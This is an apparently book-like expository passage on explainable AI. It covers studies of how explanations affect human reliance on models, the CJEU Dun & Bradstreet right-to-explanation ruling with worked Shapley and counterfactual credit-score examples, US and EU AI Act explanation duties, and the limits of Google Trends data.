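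The poor results in Spain had already shown that something was wrong, so the maps helped by suggesting what it was. DeGrave and colleagues also had some idea of what to look for, since an earlier study had found that pneumonia models could use text on X-rays. The case therefore fits Adebayo and colleagues' finding that explanations work best for visible cues that people already suspect. But testing at new hospitals cannot fully replace explanations. For example, a network can often tell a patient's sex from an X-ray, and if more men than women have the disease at both the old and new hospitals, this shortcut will improve the score at both.

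Some shortcuts in such data would be difficult to see on any map. Sharpness, for example, is a property of the whole image, like the sepia tone that LIME cannot explain. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes testing the data directly, using networks that each detect one particular shortcut. If a network trained to detect only sharpness can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, then sharpness is a shortcut in that dataset. COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, had shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast, while three datasets curated by medical professionals had neither.

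## Showing people how a house price model works

Engineers looking for faults in a classifier can study many explanations, but most other users see one case at a time and have to decide whether to accept each prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people make that decision. Participants in the wolf and husky experiment had reported whether they trusted a classifier. In these four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help, so the researchers could measure their behavior as well as their opinions.

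### One model, presented four ways

The apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York, and the model was a linear regression. Every participant saw eight facts about each apartment: its bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and distances from the subway and a school. The team randomly assigned people to a model that used two of these features or one that used all eight, and either showed or hid the weights. Anyone who saw the workings of the two-feature model could read the whole rule:

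price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

The two models gave the same rounded prediction for all but one apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the team presented the model. In the first two experiments, another group estimated prices without a model.

In the main version, participants practised on ten apartments and learned their true prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction m, and gave their own estimate u. The gap between their guess and m measured how well they understood the model. On ten ordinary apartments, |m − u| measured how closely they followed the model, which was usually wise because it was more accurate than they were. The model's predictions for the last two apartments were far too high, so a large |m − u| meant that participants had corrected the mistake.

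The oddest apartment, which the team invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The rule prices it at 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = 1,516,000 dollars. With one bathroom, the price would be 816,000 dollars. Few buyers would pay 700,000 dollars for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment.

### Better understanding, worse correction

People who saw the two-feature rule were the best at predicting the model's answers. In a pilot for the third experiment, their first price estimates were also closer to the model's prediction, which they had not yet seen. They had apparently learned the rule and begun to use it themselves.

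But they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments than people who saw the eight-feature black box. The team designed the first experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 50,000 dollars, so a smaller one may exist. All the groups with a model did better than the group without one, but on average they would have done better still by copying the model's prediction. In the first two experiments, the group that saw all eight weights was the worst of these at predicting the model's output, strayed furthest from it on ordinary apartments and made the largest errors.

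The most surprising result concerned the three-bathroom apartment.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of visible workings on correcting the large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to resemble the rest of the US | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before meeting the model | No significant difference |
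| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about the unusual layout | People corrected it less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

A model could make people's price estimates less accurate even when it was a black box. A real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment had sold for $649,000, and the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. Participants with a model improved on its prediction, but those without one came closer to the true price.

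### Why visible workings might hide a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a display full of numbers distracts people from the apartment itself. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, may have added to the problem. In the first two experiments, people could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own estimate. Those who knew the rule had guessed a high price, while the others had guessed a lower one, apparently because they assumed the model would predict less for an apartment with a strange layout.

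The third experiment fits this account, because people had already looked at each apartment and had their own earlier price as an anchor. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, but showing people the model's workings still made them worse at correcting the error when they saw no warning, so anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole explanation.

The effect of the warning is consistent with information overload but does not prove it, because a message pointing out the strange layout would help anyone who had overlooked it, whatever the reason. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, whose workings consist of just three numbers, so overload seems unlikely. People may instead have followed the rule because they understood it, a possibility the team had raised before the first experiment. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing some participants equally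 detailed but irrelevant numbers. If overload is the cause, these numbers should do as much harm as the weights.

The model's workings were very useful to the researchers themselves, who noticed the large weight on bathrooms and designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit it. A readable model may therefore help someone who has set aside time to look for faults, as Caruana and colleagues did with the pneumonia curves, but not someone trying to price an apartment.

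### What an interface adds to an explanation

An explanation's effect can depend on the interface, which determines what people see, when they see it, in how much detail, and whether they can question or change the model. The warning about the layout improved people's estimates even though it did not explain how the model worked. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases automatically.

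They also suggest asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model's. This protects against bad advice but might also make people slower to accept good advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. The better order presumably depends on how often the model is right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes timing explanations according to the user's state of mind, and offering reasons in support of a prediction only when the user's trust is low.

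Too much detail can make even a transparent model unusable. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested an image classifier that identifies birds by working through a tree of yes-or-no comparisons with training images. The tree has 511 decision points, and one prediction takes up to ten steps. Pilot participants found this overwhelming, so the team asked people to make only the last two decisions. For the house price model, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the weights until the user asks for them.

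Some interfaces also let people experiment. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (XAI is short for explainable AI), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) gave participants a tool for changing a loan applicant's details and seeing the new prediction. With a similar tool, a user of the apartment model could discover the fault by adding bathrooms and seeing the predicted price rise. Editing the model has a wider effect than overruling a prediction, which corrects only one case. A doctor who redraws the asthma curve in the pneumonia model changes the prediction for every future patient with asthma.

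### Trust can rise while decisions get worse

Such designs are meant to produce appropriate reliance, which means that people follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is overruling it when it is right. A general increase in trust reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, so it can help or harm.

In a made-up example, a loan officer decides 100 applications with the help of a model that is right about 70 of them. Each decision is yes or no, so overruling a wrong prediction always gives the right answer.

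| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's trust in the model, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Right predictions followed, out of 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Wrong predictions followed, out of 30 | 12 | 24 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 78 | 71 |

Without explanations, the officer gets 60 decisions right by following the model and 18 by overruling it. With explanations, the officer follows five more right predictions but also twelve more wrong ones, and so makes seven fewer correct decisions. The explanations would still look successful if they were judged by a survey of trust or by how often the officer accepts the model's advice, which rises from 72 times to 89.

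In studies by Kim and colleagues with nearly 1,000 people in all, participants found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they saw four predictions for one image, each with its explanation, they picked the correct one only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The team had hidden the names of the predicted classes, so people had to rely on the explanations rather than what they knew about birds.

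*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured people's confidence and accuracy on a difficult task. Participants were right 37.0 per cent of the time on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages, but the explanation did not improve their accuracy. The test statistics imply about 27 participants, so the study was small.

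### Anaesthetists with a warning display, clinicians with a biased model

Two medical studies seem to disagree about whether explanations help. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, built a system called Prescience that estimates the risk of low blood oxygen in the next five minutes. They developed it with records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. Its display breaks the risk down into factors that multiply together. In one example, the patient's high body mass index multiplies the usual odds by 1.9, shallow breaths by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and everything else by 1.2:

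1.9 × 1.4 × 0.75 × 1.2 ≈ 2.4

The odds are therefore 2.4 times the usual level. An anaesthetist can't change the patient's weight during an operation but can do something about shallow breathing, so the breakdown can help the anaesthetist decide what to do as well as how worried to be.

Five anaesthetists estimated the risk from replayed records of real operations. Each had the system's help on about half of the cases.

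| AUROC | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at any time, judged before the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Risk in the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The help was substantial, but the anaesthetists always saw the predicted risk together with its explanation, so we can't tell from the study whether the explanation contributed anything. Prescience alone was the most accurate, and when the anaesthetists departed from its estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that doctors who now anticipate 15 per cent of episodes could anticipate 30 per cent. But the 15 per cent is an assumption, and the test used recordings, so nobody could act on a warning. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, report that machine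 learning models in this field are still largely unused at the bedside.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran the comparison that the Prescience study lacked. The Hospitalist reports that they randomly assigned 226 hospital clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), two of the nine came without AI input, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one the team had deliberately biased.

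According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), the standard model with image-based explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the unaided level. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not prevent the drop. These clinicians had the medical knowledge to recognise a bad reason, but they either didn't see one in the images or didn't act on it.

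The results are compatible because Lundberg and colleagues tested whether a good model helps doctors, while Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect doctors from a bad one. A list of named factors might offer more protection than a picture, since a doctor can see at once that a factor is irrelevant, but nobody tested this by giving the anaesthetists a faulty version of Prescience.

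Another study measured the effects of the prediction and the explanation separately, using a model that was mostly right. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5 per cent unaided, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

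### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects by Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The Prescience study has the same pattern.

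Results did not differ significantly between experiments with and without explanations. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues in 2022 also found that people typically made no better decisions with a prediction and an explanation than with the prediction alone. These are averages over very different tasks and kinds of explanation, so some explanations may help and others harm. Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that researchers spend less effort on explanations and more on how to divide work between people and machines.

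The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface for several tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
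| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI has made a mistake. This would explain much of the disappointment with explanations, because users need some independent knowledge of the subject to recognise a bad reason.

### Explanations in conversation

Language models can now explain a prediction in fluent prose and answer questions about it. A study by He et al. tested whether this helps by asking 306 people to judge loan applications before and after seeing an AI's advice. Some used a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, and others got the same kinds of information through a conversation. The conversation improved understanding somewhat and increased trust, but both groups relied on the AI too much, and adding a language model made this worse. He et al. attribute the overreliance to the illusion of explanatory depth,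 in which people overestimate how well they understand something because they have heard it explained.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested how the style of an explanation affects people's decisions. Their 320 participants predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. All of them saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but further analysis suggested that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. People followed the model less with extremely persuasive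 explanations than with neutral ones and took longer to decide, so the extreme style seems to have put them off.

Spitzer and colleagues got a more encouraging result with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who had no AI help, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, was much less useful. Radiologists who saw the list usually followed its top suggestion when that suggestion was wrong.

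The figures reported by Spitzer and colleagues give limited support to their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. The radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about 30 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and 25 to 31 per cent of the time with little or no explanation. They also accepted correct diagnoses as readily when the reasoning was faulty (94.0 per cent) as when it was sound (90.8 per cent), so they do not seem to have checked it closely. Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it did not. A statistical adjustment for this still favoured the step-by-step format, but the format had no significant advantage in cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or equally wrong.

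People can outperform a model when its mistakes conflict with common sense and they have time to learn where it fails. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained an explainable boosting machine to predict bicycle hire. This is the same type of readable model as in the study of round numbers in medicine. The researchers deliberately gave it too little data, so it made implausible predictions such as higher demand in strong winds. The 42 participants knew that the model was imperfect, saw its curves, and practised on 16 cases with feedback. On new cases, their average error was 99 bicycles, compared with 121 for the model.

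During practice, half of the participants could question a language model about the curves, and the others had a fixed list of questions and answers. The two groups did equally well, although few people used either kind of help much. Everyone saw the curves, so the pilot does not show whether the curves helped or whether feedback and ordinary knowledge about cycling would have been enough.

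## Explaining a credit score after a refused phone contract

The participants in these experiments could overrule a model they doubted, but someone rejected on the basis of a model's output cannot, and may need an explanation to get the decision changed. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the court papers as CK because an automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. Her attempts to find out why led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union on how much a company must explain.

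The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit scores to other businesses. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company appealed, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough for CK to understand how the company arrived at her score.

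That ruling was final, but the Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce it, decided the company had already complied, even though it had given CK nothing new. She went to court again. By then there were clear signs that the company's information was wrong, since it included a score showing very good credit standing.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor, the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice whether European law required this much disclosure.

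### What the Court of Justice required

When a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects a person, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice noted that the word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in the Dutch version, "relevant" in the Romanian and "significant" in the Spanish, and decided that the information must be all of these. It relied mainly on the purpose of the rule. The GDPR also gives people the right to contest an automated decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The Court therefore found "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result.

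A company must describe concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The company cannot refuse to explain a calculation because it is complex. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

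In Murdoch and colleagues' terms, a bare formula may have perfect descriptive accuracy but no relevance to someone who cannot work through it. "Equal weighting" is easy to read, but CK couldn't learn from it which facts counted against her or whether the company had recorded them correctly. The score that the phone company used may not even have been equally weighted. The Court said that if the real assessment differed from the equally weighted one, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference.

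A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data cannot simply withhold it. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case. This procedure also lets someone other than the company check the explanation, which matters because Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can make a biased model look harmless. The Court left CK's own dispute for the Vienna court to settle, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

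### Dividing up the lost points

The Court did not prescribe a technique. Researchers often use Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its features, or counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have produced a different result. An invented credit score with three features can show what each would tell an applicant:

score = 600 − 50A − 30M − 40B − 30MB

A is 1 for applicants under 25, M is 1 for those who have lived at their address for less than 24 months, and B is 1 for those who paid a bill late in the past year. Otherwise each is 0. The last term is an interaction, which subtracts a further 30 points from applicants who have both moved recently and paid late. The company accepts applicants who score at least 500.

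The applicant is 23, has lived at her address for 20 months and has paid one bill late. Her score is 600 − 50 − 30 − 40 − 30 = 450, so the company refuses her. A customer to whom none of these facts applied would score 600, and an explanation has to divide the 150-point difference among the three. The late bill lowers the score by 40 points if it is counted before the move and by 70 if counted after, because the interaction between them applies only once both are present. The Shapley value of each fact is its average effect over every possible order.

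| Order in which the facts are added | Age | Recent move | Late bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, move, bill | −50 | −30 | −70 |
| Age, bill, move | −50 | −60 | −40 |
| Move, age, bill | −50 | −30 | −70 |
| Move, bill, age | −50 | −30 | −70 |
| Bill, age, move | −50 | −60 | −40 |
| Bill, move, age | −50 | −60 | −40 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−50** | **−45** | **−55** |

The general formula for feature i is

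φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference customer's. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the late bill, the four possible sets give

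⅓ × (−40) + ⅙ × (−40) + ⅙ × (−70) + ⅓ × (−70) = −55

Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. He proved that it is the only method that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, a player who never makes a difference gets nothing, players who contribute identically get equal shares, and when two games are combined, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games. These conditions are enough to derive the result without listing any orders if each term of the credit score is treated as a separate game. The first three terms belong to age, the move and the bill respectively. The interaction depends on the move and the bill in the same way, so each gets half of its 30 points. That gives −30 − 15 = −45 for the move and −40 − 15 = −55 for the bill.

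Three features give only eight sets to evaluate, but 30 give more than a billion. Software therefore usually has to estimate the values or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

The applicant now knows that the late bill counted most, so she can dispute it if the company has confused her with someone else who paid late. Removing the bill from her record would raise her score by 70 points, because the interaction would disappear too, but she could easily misread the numbers and expect a gain of 55. Shapley values alone also don't show that she was 50 points short of acceptance.

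### The smallest change that would have worked

A counterfactual explanation does give her that kind of information. One way to find it is to search for an altered applicant x′ who is as close as possible to the real applicant x but would be accepted:

minimise Σⱼ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| / sⱼ such that f(x′) ≥ 500

f is the score, and sⱼ is the typical spread of feature j among customers, which makes years, months and bills comparable. Suppose the spreads are 15 years for age, 60 months for time at an address and 0.5 for the number of late bills.

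| Change | Size of the change | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 instead of 23 | 2 / 15 = 0.13 | 500 |
| 24 months at her address instead of 20 | 4 / 60 = 0.07 | 510 |
| No late bill instead of one | 1 / 0.5 = 2 | 520 |

Any one of these changes would have been enough, and the change in time at her address is the smallest. The company could tell her that it would have accepted her if she had lived there for four more months. This explanation is short, true and close to what the Court of Justice suggested. It also reveals little of the formula, and an authority with access to the model could check it by changing one number and recalculating the score.

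However, the counterfactual leaves out the late bill, which has the largest contribution under Shapley's method. If the record of the bill is wrong, the applicant has grounds to contest the decision, but the explanation gives her no reason to check it. She would probably wait four months instead. A counterfactual can therefore be accurate and still fail to serve the purpose the Court gave for the right.

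Changing the spreads can change the advice. If the spread for time at an address were 20 months instead of 60, four more months would count as 0.20, and the smallest change would be for her to be two years older, which she can't act on. A company could restrict the search to things people can change, but then the explanation would never include age, even if age was the main reason for a refusal or the law barred the company from using it. Advice to wait also assumes that the company will still use the same formula in four months.

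### When the methods disagree

Other reasonable methods divide the same 150 points differently. One undoes each fact by itself and records how far the applicant's score rises. Another starts from the reference customer and adds each fact by itself. LIME gives a third set of numbers when it is set to halve a copy's weight for each altered fact.

| Method | Age | Recent move | Late bill |
|---|---|---|---|
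| Shapley values | −50 | −45 | −55 |
| LIME | −50 | −50 | −60 |
| Undoing one fact | −50 | −60 | −70 |
| Adding one fact to the reference | −50 | −30 | −40 |

None of these results is a mistake, even though, for the same formula and applicant, age is the most important reason in the last row and the least important in the row above it. The methods measure different things, and the interaction makes their results differ. A company that can see the results before choosing a method can therefore choose which reason to put first.

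The explanation also depends on the choice of reference. The applicant scores 70 points lower than a 23-year-old who has also moved recently but has always paid on time, and the late bill accounts for the whole difference.

Correlated features make Shapley values ambiguous in another way. Suppose a simpler score starts at 600, deducts 60 points for a recent move and ignores age. Half of all applicants are under 25. All of them have moved recently, and no older applicant has. The average score is 570 and a young applicant gets 540, so the explanation has to account for a difference of 30 points.

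To compute v(S), an analyst has to decide how to handle the features outside S. One option is to fill them in from randomly chosen applicants, ignoring any correlation with the features in S. Knowing the applicant's age then doesn't change the expected score, so age gets 0 and the move gets −30. The other option is to average only over applicants who share the known features. Knowing either that the applicant is under 25 or that they have moved then lowers the expected score to 540. Whichever feature is added first gets the full −30, so each averages −15.

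The first option describes the formula correctly but relies on imaginary people, such as a 20-year-old who has not moved for years. The second uses only realistic people but attributes an effect to age, which the formula doesn't use. The first seems better for CK's purposes, because the Court asked for the procedure the company applied. A regulator looking for indirect discrimination might learn more from the second, which shows that the deduction for moving affects only young people.

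### A letter that would help the applicant

For the three-feature score, the company could avoid most of these problems by describing the facts, the interaction and every single change that would have been enough:

> We used your age (23), the time you have lived at your address (20 months) and one bill you paid late this year. Each of these lowered your score, and the late bill counted for more because you had moved recently. You scored 450, and we accept customers who score 500 or more. We would have accepted you if you had been 25, had lived at your address for 24 months, or had paid the bill on time. If any of these details is wrong, you can ask a member of staff to review the decision.

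This explanation probably meets the Court's standard without giving the formula or any Shapley values. The applicant can check each fact, and can object to the use of her age even if the facts are right. The explanation reveals two of the company's cut-offs, and an authority might have to weigh such a disclosure against a claim of secrecy.

A score with hundreds of features is harder to explain this way, because the company has to decide which ones to mention. It could use Shapley values to choose them, provided it fixed the method and the reference in advance, or it could switch to a transparent model.

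### The duty to give reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Congress added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and it took effect a year later. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific reasons or explain how to ask for them, whether a person or a model made the decision. Telling the applicant that their score was too low is not enough.

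The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this duty to machine learning in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders had to give the reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. According to Federal Financial Analytics' *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, lenders remained responsible even when another company had supplied the model. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not pick reasons from its sample checklist if those reasons did not accurately describe the decision.

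The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025. Its list of *Withdrawn Guidance* gives 12 May as the date for the first, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* includes the second among the documents withdrawn that month. The CFPB dropped its published interpretation, but the Act still requires specific reasons.

An American notice can give much less detail than the letter above. The official commentary on the regulation that implements the Act has long allowed a lender to write "length of residence" without explaining how it affected the decision. It also lets lenders select reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with either the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed, and the two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal. The reasons can also depend on the method used to explain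 the score. If the invented company named only two reasons, it would give the late bill and age if it used Shapley values, but the late bill and the move if it undid one fact at a time.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds another right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, this right applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

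Article 86 applies only where other EU law, such as the GDPR, does not already provide the same right. It mainly extends the right to decisions in which a person takes part. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* page reproduces a recital that describes decisions "based mainly upon the output" of an AI system, whereas the GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice narrowed this difference in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, when it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score.

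| | US credit law | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Refusals of credit, by people or machines | Significant decisions made solely by machine | Significant decisions based on a listed high-risk system |
| What the person can learn | The specific reasons | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
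| In effect for credit scores | Since 1977 | Since 2018 | From 2 December 2027 |

The last date results from a recent postponement. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, moved the rules that classify credit scoring and similar uses as high-risk to December 2027. The regulation did not amend Article 86. The European Commission explained before the postponement became law, in slides circulated in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that Article 86 might already apply but would have no practical effect while no system counted as high-risk.

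Even after that date, a lender that keeps an old scoring model unchanged could fall outside Article 86. Under the amended Act, the rules apply to a high-risk system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

Companies also have little guidance on what to write. A manual by the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center (2025) for the Austrian social affairs ministry notes that Article 86 contains no detailed instructions on how to comply. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the judgment in CK's case should guide the interpretation of Article 86, because both rights exist so that people can use other rights. BEUC wants companies to provide explanations without waiting for a request, and to give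 reasons promptly if they refuse one. These are a consumer group's proposals, and the text of Article 86 requires neither.

Until December 2027, a person in CK's position has to rely on the GDPR, which may itself change. In August, Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* that a second regulation that would amend the GDPR and other laws was still before the European Parliament.

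## Measuring public interest in explanations

CK went to court for an explanation, but her case doesn't show how many other people want one. Researchers have tried to measure this using Google searches, counts of papers on the subject, surveys, and experiments. Searches and papers have both increased enormously, but neither is a good measure of what the public wants. The surveys are more informative. Participants generally valued explanations but often gave them up for better accuracy.

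### Searches for explainable AI

In their short history of the field, Molnar and colleagues wrote that interest in interpretability rose sharply around 2015. They looked up "Interpretable Machine Learning" and "Explainable AI" on Google Trends in August 2020, and also looked at research articles with the same keywords. The rise came a few years after a deep neural network won the ImageNet image recognition contest, which fits the idea that people began asking for explanations when the best models became hard to understand. Adadi and Berrada had made a similar argument in their 2018 survey of the field, *Peeking inside the black-box*.

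*The Evolution of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Santana, Souza et al., 2026) updates the search evidence with Google Trends data on worldwide searches for the topic "explainable artificial intelligence" over the five years to 18 February 2026. The Google Trends index, which runs from 0 to 100, rose from roughly 10–15 in 2022 to 20–25 by mid-2023, briefly jumped to nearly 100 that year, and fell back. In 2025 it climbed to between 90 and 100 and stayed there for months.

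Much of the rise to the high values of 2025 may come from people looking for xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. The fastest-growing related searches listed by Santana and colleagues included "XAI Musk", "XAI token" and "Grok", the name of the company's chatbot. Santana and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they first interpret the high values as a sign that explainability has become an established requirement, perhaps because of audits and compliance. Searches for "explainable AI" and "AI explainability" also grew, by 200 to 250 per cent, so interest in the subject probably did increase, but the curve cannot show by how much.

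Other users of Google Trends have had the same trouble with ambiguous words. In *Analyzing and modeling public interest in fishery resources*, Ota and Hayashizaki (2026) found that one Japanese spelling of *sanma*, the Pacific saury, mostly brought up a person with that name, so they switched to another spelling. Changing the spelling doesn't work for XAI because Google ignores capital letters, so Santana and colleagues recommend using the full phrase.

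### How Google Trends calculates its index

Google Trends uses a sample of searches and leaves out repeated ones. A user can look up a term, which covers searches containing those words, or a topic. According to *Google Trends Data*, a methodological note from the OECD's website on AI policy, a topic groups alternative spellings, names in other languages and related words. Molnar and colleagues used terms, so they missed searches in Portuguese or Japanese. Santana and colleagues used a topic, which includes those searches but depends on Google to decide what belongs in it.

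The index measures a share of all searches and not a number of searches. For month t it is

index(t) = 100 × share(t) / largest share in any month

where share(t) is the number of searches for the subject divided by the number of all searches that month. An invented country shows what this can do to a rare subject.

| Month | All searches | Searches for the subject | Share per million | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
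| January 2015 | 1 billion | 300 | 0.3 | 3 |
| January 2020 | 2 billion | 16,800 | 8.4 | 84 |
| June 2020 (the peak) | 2 billion | 20,000 | 10 | 100 |

Public interest in the subject was small, even though the index rises from 3 to 84 in five years. In January 2020, only one search in about 119,000 concerned it, and 4,200 students who each looked it up on four different days would account for all of those searches. If the weather attracted 20 million searches that month, a chart with both subjects on the same scale would put the weather near 100 and the other subject at zero. On a separate chart, the weather's curve might be flat because interest in it was always high.

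Sampling makes the low end of such a curve unreliable. *Evaluating the Mainstream Influence of Cardiothoracic Surgical Research* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the sample size as 1 per cent. In the invented country, the sample for January 2015 would then contain about three searches for the subject, but could easily contain one or five by chance. The rise to 84 would look 84-fold from one and 17-fold from five. This is a particular problem for dating the start of a trend, when the numbers are smallest.

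The index also changes with the period the chart covers. Suppose a company with a similar name appears in 2023 and pushes the subject's share to 40 per million. On a chart that includes 2023, the value for January 2020 drops from 84 to 21 and the value for January 2015 drops below 1, although the number of searches in those months hasn't changed. Nobody can join the curve that Molnar and colleagues used to the later one from Santana and colleagues, because each is scaled to its own peak. Values for different countries are not comparable either when each country has its own scale. A value of 100 in both Finland and India means only that each country was at its own maximum.

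### Who is searching

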